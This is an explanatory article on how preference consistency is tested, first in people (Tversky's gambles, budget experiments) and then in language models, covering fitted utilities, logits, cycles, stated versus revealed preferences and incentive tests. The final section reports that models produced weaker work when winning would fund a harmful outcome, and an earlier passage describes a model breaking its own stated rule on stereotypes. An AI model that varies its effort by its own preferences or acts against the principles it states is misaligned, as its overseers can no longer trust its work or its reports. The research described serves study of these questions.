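In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution to test the gambles data. With their correction, only one of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the same data against mixtures of orderings. Six students' frequencies violated at least one triangle inequality, but only one student's violations were clearly too large to attribute to chance. The student described above violated six of the inequalities, but the largest sum was only 1.15, and the limit is 1. Sampling error alone would produce a deviation this serious about a third of the time.

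Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 people they had not screened. Each person made 20 choices per pair in three sets of five gambles: Tversky's at 2007 prices, a set with equal average winnings, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the 54 data sets, 23 satisfied every triangle inequality exactly. Only two violated them significantly, and both came from the same person.

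Counting cycles would have been misleading, because the two data sets with significant violations contained 29 and 46 cyclic triples, while the others contained between 0 and 55. An indifferent person who has to pick one option each time will pick at random, and with an odd number of repetitions their majority choices among three options will form a cycle a quarter of the time. More repetitions don't reduce that probability, but they bring the choice frequencies closer to 50 per cent, so a test that uses the frequencies can show that the cycle is consistent with chance.

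Sparse data can also lead to the opposite error, a failure to reject transitivity when it is false. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) compared specific models of how people might produce cycles, using Tversky's data and four later studies of the same gambles. The studies had 116 participants, of whom 26 had been screened out before the main experiments. For 41 people, the data gave strong statistical support to a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity. For 27, the supported model also violated the triangle inequality, so a mixture of orderings would not explain their choices either.

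Chance is unlikely to explain most of these cases, because separate data often predicted who would have cycles. Ranyard and colleagues used screening sessions or other choices by the same people to predict who would violate weak stochastic transitivity. They found strong support for a violating model in 20 of the 29 participants they expected to violate it, and in five of the 31 they expected not to.

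The best-supported explanation was usually a version of Tversky's additive difference model rather than his lexicographic semiorder. In the additive difference model, the chooser compares two options attribute by attribute, converts each difference into an advantage for one of them and adds up the advantages. Suppose someone counts 1.5 points for each step in the prize, but squares the number of steps in probability. Between adjacent options such as a and b, they prefer the larger prize, by 1.5 points to 1. Between a and e, which are four steps apart, they prefer the better odds, by 16 points to 6. Their preferences are therefore cyclic, even though they weigh both attributes in every choice. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the model is transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference.

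Other tests have also produced evidence against the semiorder. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices between gambles were compatible with any version of it. All this evidence comes from gambles designed to produce cycles, so it shows that some people can have cyclic preferences but not how common such preferences are in ordinary decisions.

Passing these tests doesn't count against strict rankings either, because a lexicographic ordering without thresholds is transitive and passes them all. Evidence for such an ordering has to come from how well it predicts choices, as in the studies of laptops and tablets.

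### When the menu changes the value

Pairwise tests can miss a violation that appears only on larger menus. Suppose the courier takes B over A on 73 per cent of days, and the city then opens a third route that is slightly worse than B in every way. If the courier now takes B on 80 per cent of days, no single mixture of orderings fits both menus. Any ordering that puts B first among the three routes also puts it above A, so adding a route cannot raise B's share if the mixture stays the same.

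Srivastava and Schrater (2012), in *Rational inference of relative preferences*, respond to effects of this kind by dropping the assumption that each option has a fixed value. In their theory, an agent infers how desirable an option is by comparing it with the others available, so its preferences can change with the menu even though it reasons rationally. They also identify when such an agent behaves exactly like one with a fixed ordinal utility function. In those conditions, an observer could not tell the two agents apart but could safely use one ordering to predict both.

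### Budget experiments

Economists usually run the GARP test on many different budgets, each offered once, instead of repeating the same pairs. Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 budgets each (*Who Is (More) Rational?*, 2013). Participants divided points between two accounts at an exchange rate that changed with each budget, knowing that the computer would pay out only one account and that each was equally likely to be chosen. The average CCEI was 0.881, where 1 means the choices are consistent with some utility function, apart from exact ties. In an earlier laboratory study with 50 budgets, 93 students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, and 60 of them scored above 0.95.

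Scores in the Dutch study were lower among older people and those with less income or education. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. That suggests the scores measure something that matters outside the experiment, but it doesn't prove that consistency makes people richer.

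A high score also doesn't mean the choices were sensible. Someone who puts every point in the same account scores 1, even when that account is more expensive. Since both accounts were equally likely to pay, swapping their prices should swap the amounts in them. Choi and colleagues therefore added a mirror image of each person's choices to the data and recalculated the index, and the average fell to 0.733.

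In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) used three accounts and 50 budgets, which can reveal longer cycles in which no two choices contradict each other. Only 16.1 per cent of participants were perfectly consistent, though 63.1 per cent scored above 0.95 on the CCEI. Everyone who violated GARP also contradicted themselves on some pair of budgets. A person with stable cyclic preferences and no noise would not do that, so such preferences alone can't explain the violations. Noise or changing tastes could, but the CCEI can't distinguish between them because it measures only the size of the inconsistencies.

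### Would random choices pass?

A good score is informative only if a bad chooser would probably have done worse. The shopper who bought bread and fruit on two days passed the GARP test, but almost anyone would have. Fruit was more expensive on day 2, so every bundle the shopper could afford that day had also been affordable on day 1. Only a shopper who bought no fruit on day 1 and some on day 2 could have failed.

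In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed a benchmark for this problem. The observer simulates a shopper who picks a random point on each budget line, then calculates how often that shopper violates GARP. Suppose the shopper has 12 to spend each day on two goods, priced at 1 and 2 on the first day and 2 and 1 on the second. The two budget lines cross where the shopper buys four of each good. The shopper violates GARP only if each day's purchase was also affordable on the other day. This is true of a third of each line, so a random shopper fails only one time in nine. With 25 such pairs of budgets, the chance of failing at least once rises to about 95 per cent, even if the observer compares purchases only within each pair.

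When options are offered in pairs, an agent choosing at random produces a cycle among three options a quarter of the time. With five options and one choice from each of the ten pairs, only 120 of the 1,024 patterns fit an ordering, so random choices pass about 12 per cent of the time. But adding options does not always improve the test if the observer simply counts cycles. Tversky noted that with many options, even the most cyclic preferences possible make little more than a quarter of the triples cyclic (at most 31 per cent with 15 options), while random choice makes a quarter cyclic on average. He recommended repeating the choices among a few well-chosen options many times.

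The spacing of those options also affects what an observer finds. Tversky offered 36 other students three sets of gambles. In the original set, 13 of them chose mostly by prize between neighbouring gambles and by probability between the extreme ones. Only six did so when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight did when he reduced the steps in the prize from 25 cents to 10.

Bronars's benchmark doesn't measure how well a test detects other kinds of inconsistency. Regenwetter and colleagues checked their test against 1,000 randomly chosen sets of probabilities that no mixture of orderings could produce, and it rejected 76.6 per cent of them. That is reasonable power on average, but small violations are harder to detect. A chooser who follows Tversky's rule but often makes mistakes may produce only small violations.

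### Pooling people and contexts

Pooling the choices of three people with the orders ABC, BCA and CAB creates a majority cycle, even though no individual's preferences are cyclic. Pooling can also hide cycles. If half a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and the other half has the reverse cycle, each option in a pair is chosen 50 per cent of the time and the group looks indifferent.

Pooling is safer with the triangle inequality, but only for detecting violations. If everyone's choices come from a mixture of orderings, so do the pooled choices, because the pool is a larger mixture. A significant violation in pooled data is therefore evidence that at least some individuals' choices don't come from such a mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues found only four significant violations in 107 pooled data sets, but this isn't evidence that any individual would pass the test, because it is compatible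 with many of them having cycles that cancelled out in the pool.

The same problem arises when an observer pools one agent's choices across contexts. Suppose the courier's choices depend on the weather, with equally many dry and wet days:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C | Majority order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry days | 90% | 90% | 40% | A, C, B |
| Wet days | 40% | 90% | 90% | B, A, C |
| All days | 65% | 90% | 65% | A, B, C |

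The pooled frequencies satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, but they give an order that the courier doesn't follow in either kind of weather. Wasson and colleagues found the same effect when they averaged language models' moral judgements. An observer can avoid it by testing each context separately before pooling, but this requires enough choices in each context.

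## What language models' choices reveal

Language models are convenient subjects for tests like these because an observer can ask the same question thousands of times, and if each question starts a new conversation, earlier answers cannot influence later ones. For some models, the observer can also read the exact probability of each answer. But small changes to a prompt can change the answer, so the observer has to decide which differences between prompts should matter, as the courier's observer did with closed roads.

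### From forced choices to utilities

The usual method starts with a list of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas. The prompt presents two of them, labelled A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. Researchers then either collect many replies and count them, or read the probabilities that the model assigns to A and B as its first token. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time.)

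Many models favour an option because of its position, so researchers ask each question twice, swapping the options the second time. Suppose the log odds of choosing the pandas are 3 when they come first and −1 when they come second. If coming first adds the same amount to either option's log odds, that amount is 2. Without the position effect, the log odds of choosing the pandas would be 1, which means the model would choose them 73 per cent of the time.

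Researchers then give each outcome one utility and adjust the utilities until the predicted choices match the observed ones as closely as possible. They usually predict the choices with Thurstone's model, which assumes normal noise, or the Bradley–Terry model. They leave some pairs out of the fit and check whether the utilities predict the language model's choices on those pairs.

Much of the recent work follows *Utility Engineering*, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety released in February 2025. They fitted a Thurstonian model to language models' choices across many scenarios. According to the paper's abstract, the choices were highly coherent, and more so in larger models. Andrews adds that the larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* presented the results as a challenge to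 the view that a model's outputs merely reflect biases in its training data.

Coherence alone cannot settle that question. A model that had only learned which answers people usually give would also choose to save 60 people over one, and its answers could fit a utility function closely. Later researchers have questioned whether a single ordering fits the model's choices and whether it affects its other behavior.

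In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. For each model, they fitted separate utilities to outcomes about religions, animals, countries and government policies. The 28 fits predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and the worst predicted 88.9 per cent.

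Some of these predictions were easy because outcomes in the first three domains combined a group with a number of lives saved, and the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved from the same group. The policies had no such numbers, and average accuracy was lowest for them, at 92.1 per cent. That is still high, so one utility per outcome summarises most of these models' choices well.

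### Why single-token choices have the logit form

Before producing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, which the user or developer sets. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/τ. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that when the model must answer with one token, its choice therefore matches utility plus Gumbel noise exactly. Economists studying people have to assume this form and infer the utilities from choices, but anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model directly because its parameters are public.

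The match is exact only within one prompt, because the logits belong to the labels A and B in that prompt, not to pandas or people. Any two positive probabilities can be written in this form, so the formula by itself is not evidence of a stable preference. Buchanan and Foster note that the ranking within one menu is transitive by construction. Only choices from separate menus can show whether the model has an ordering of the outcomes themselves.

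If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the logits for its final answer depend on what it happened to write, so a single reading of them doesn't give the overall probability of each choice. Researchers who rely on first-token probabilities therefore switch reasoning off.

### Six tests with investment portfolios

Buchanan and Foster offered portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, to twelve models that did not reason before answering. Seven were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The others were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives the range of the models' average scores on six tests:

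| Test | What a score of 1 requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model gives no probability to anything except the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the more likely choice | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | A portfolio that gradually improves from worse than another to better passes through indifference | 1.000 for all |
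| Transitivity | Choices from three separate pairs fit one order | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Eleven of the twelve models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. The models did much worse on reflexivity and independence. On a single menu, an independence score of 0.122 means the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

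Low scores on these two tests partly reflect decisiveness. A model that chose at random would score 1 on both, because its odds would always be even. Llama 3.1 8B scored best on both tests, and its logits were the least sensitive to differences in the portfolios' value. Gemma 4 31B had the most sensitive logits and the worst independence score. The odds between two portfolios can also change a great deal without changing which one ranks higher.

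Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk, using the utility function

utility = expected return − r × (expected return² + standard deviation²),

with both quantities in per cent. All twelve models were risk averse, with r between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio returns 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 20, and another returns 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 35. An investor is indifferent between them at r = 0.0044, so the estimates imply that Qwen prefers the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

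### Recovering what training put in

Researchers can check inferred preferences by first training a model to have known ones. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two target values of r, and its later choices closely matched both. This is a favourable test, because training adjusted the model's probabilities for the same kind of choice that the researchers then measured.

Developers usually reward whole responses instead. Recovering that reward is a problem for IRL, in which the state is the text so far and each action is the next token. A common training objective is the expected reward minus a penalty, c times a measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. If training reaches the optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x satisfies

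R(x, y) = c ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + K(x),

where π₀ is the model before training, π is the model afterwards, and K(x) is an unknown number for each prompt. If training triples the probability of one response and leaves another's unchanged, the first has the higher reward by c ln 3, or about 1.1c.

Someone with both versions of the model could therefore work out how the rewards for two responses to the same prompt compare. They could not compare rewards across different prompts, for the same reason that the courier's choices never showed how good each state was. If training stopped short of the optimum, the formula gives a reward that explains the finished model's behaviour, but this reward may differ from the one the developers used.

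### Budget tests

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide and tested its choices against GARP. Andrews reports that its average CCEI was above 0.997 for decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. But the budgets were relatively few and each covered only two goods, so the test could not reveal cycles that require three or more goods.

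Consistency also depends on the prompt. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to answer as a particular expert, such as an economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each set of questions, since there is no obvious reason for choices made in different roles to agree. Andrews also reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in 2026, but substantially fewer when models used more tokens to reason.

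### One ordering, several or none

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ordering plus noise can explain a model's choices. They used seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. Two factual tasks asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two tasks asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers presented all 1,225 pairs in both orders and four wordings.

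If every item has a fixed utility and the noise is independent with the same distribution for each item, choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measured how much the models' choices violated this condition and simulated how large a violation sampling error would produce. They rejected the hypothesis of a single ordering with independent noise in nearly all combinations of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

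A bonus for the option listed first can create such a cycle by itself. Suppose A, B and C have utilities 0, 0.75 and 1.5, and being listed first adds 1 to an option's utility. If every prompt lists the options alphabetically, the model chooses A over B and B over C, but C over A. Presenting each pair in both orders equally often cancels a constant bonus, but Chawla and colleagues still found violations when they combined the two orders. They also found violations within each fixed order and wording.

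The test does not rule out one ordering with noise that similar items share, like the courier's new lane beside the old road. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate shared noise from their preferred explanation, which is that a model switches between several orderings. In their mixture model, the language model follows ordering k with probability πₖ, and then chooses item i over item j with probability

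αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))).

Here θᵢₖ is the utility of item i in ordering k, and αₖ is how often the choice is a coin toss. The researchers allowed up to five orderings. They held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choice in each held-out pair. In most cases the mixture matched or beat the standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item one utility. The gains were largest on half-lives and the runaway car.

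The extra orderings may reflect confusion about facts rather than different values. That seems the more likely explanation for DeepSeek-R1 14B, which put Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in the one it followed most often. In human answers to the car dilemmas, by contrast, the largest component (59 per cent) favoured saving children and pregnant women, while another (26 per cent) favoured saving people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ordering on this task, similar to the largest human one.

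Wasson and colleagues applied a stricter test to moral judgements by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. Each question described two wrongs that violated different moral principles, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which was worse. Seven principles make 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each model produced 12 sets of choices, or 60 in total:

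| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One order, with at least a 50% chance of following it on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One order, with at least a 90% chance of following it on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Any mixture of orders | 13 of 60 |

A model choosing at random would meet the first condition in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices had a good deal of structure. GPT-5.2 did best: 10 of its 12 sets met the first condition, 6 met the second and 5 met the third. But the structure often depended on the order of the two wrongs in each question, which should be irrelevant. Swapping them in every question changed the inferred ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the swap moved violations of physical care from worst of the seven to second-least bad.

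Averaging each model's 12 sets hid most of this. The averaged choices of four of the five models fitted both a single order and a mixture, and all four models ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Gemini's averaged choices fitted a mixture although none of its separate sets did. The examples may also have contributed to the common ranking, since people had rated the violations of physical care as more severe than those of loyalty at every level.

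### How a good fit can hide cycles

Zhou and Ackerman's 94.4 per cent accuracy is compatible with many cycles that noise cannot explain. Suppose a model ranks twelve outcomes consistently, except that it always chooses the last over the first. One ordering predicts 65 of the 66 pairs, or 98.5 per cent. But each of the ten outcomes in between forms a cycle with the first and last, and repeating the questions would not remove these cycles.

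The success of Chawla and colleagues' mixture is compatible with the failure of most of Wasson and colleagues' sets. Choices that fitted the mixture exactly would also pass Wasson and colleagues' mixture test, but a mixture can predict better than one ordering without fitting exactly. Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities, so even a tiny violation counts as a failure. For example, a model that chooses x over y and y over z 99.9 per cent of the time, and x over z 99 per cent of the time, follows one order almost perfectly but fails the triangle inequality, because 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 is more than 1.

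Buchanan and Foster's high transitivity scores come from an easier test. They corrected for position before checking for cycles, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each presentation order separately. Buchanan and Foster also scored each group of three portfolios on its own, while Wasson and colleagues counted a set of moral choices as passing only if all 35 groups of three passed. If each group had an independent 98 per cent chance of passing, only about half the sets would pass. Portfolios described by two numbers are also probably easier to rank than moral wrongs.

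Most of these results describe quick answers. Zhou and Ackerman also elicited preferences without reasoning, and Tak and colleagues' work suggests that reasoning might make choices more consistent. However, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B had more than one estimated ordering on each of Chawla and colleagues' four tasks.

### Asking for amounts of money

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked language models for dollar amounts instead of choices. Each prompt described a person's tastes, and the model estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms. The results therefore concern the model's estimates of someone else's preferences, which matter for software that chooses on a user's behalf.

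Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $200 for room X and $260 for room Y. If X costs $150 and Y costs $180, the user gains $50 from X and $80 from Y, so Y's price could rise by $30 before the user became indifferent between the rooms. If we ask the model directly how much Y's price could rise, its answer should also be about $30.

The researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3.6 27B and GPT-OSS 120B) 300 questions, 15 times each. They divided the questions into nine groups and gave each item the dollar value that best fit the answers. For five of the models, no set of values was consistent with the average answers in any group. Qwen failed this consistency test in only four groups, but the errors left after fitting its hotel answers were the largest of all, so its answers may have varied too much for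 the test to detect more failures.

After the best possible fit, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, but 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The direct answer differed significantly from the one implied by separate valuations in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, but the two methods clearly favoured different offers in only 2 to 13 per cent.

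So an observer could fairly often infer the right order from these models' choices and still be badly wrong about the amounts. Part of the mismatch might come from assuming that a person's gain is the item's value minus its price. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, and Ford and colleagues did not compare the models with people on the same questions.

### Stated principles and actual choices

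Observers can also ask a model directly what it values. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared these stated preferences with those models revealed in specific situations. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and rephrased each ten times. They then presented related decisions, such as whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person to avoid five, and required a one-letter answer.

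The probability of following a principle differed between the general questions and the specific decisions by an average of 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For example, a model would have a gap of 0.37 if it endorsed a principle in 90 per cent of the general questions and followed it in 53 per cent of the specific decisions.

A model's choice can differ from its answer to a general question without contradicting it. In one variant, the car hits two people instead of one to save five, and someone with a consistent ordering might accept hitting one person but not two. Another general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, and in the related decision the model has to choose as a character named Peter. A model could correctly describe most people and still have Peter choose differently. The question about gender stereotypes is a cleaner test,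 because a model that says language models should avoid them but calls a nurse "she" and an engineer "he" is breaking its own stated rule.

### Do preferred outcomes work as incentives?

If a model's fitted utilities describe its goals, the model might work harder for outcomes with high utility. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a specific outcome. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models then compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

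Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.7 to 53.6. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Larger differences in utility didn't produce one, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties, which also suggests that the promised outcome made little difference.

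The models could do better work when the prompt gave them a different reason to. Work produced after a direct appeal for maximum effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Work from prompts that called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent. When winning would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against work produced with no sponsor. The tasks therefore left room for improvement that the judges could detect, and the promised consequence could affect quality in at least some cases.

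Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. An observer should still be careful about inferring that the preferences have no effect on behaviour, which also depends on beliefs. A model might prefer that 1,000 people live but not believe that writing a better essay would save them. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and their pattern of refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. The fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model recommends or refuses better than how hard it works.
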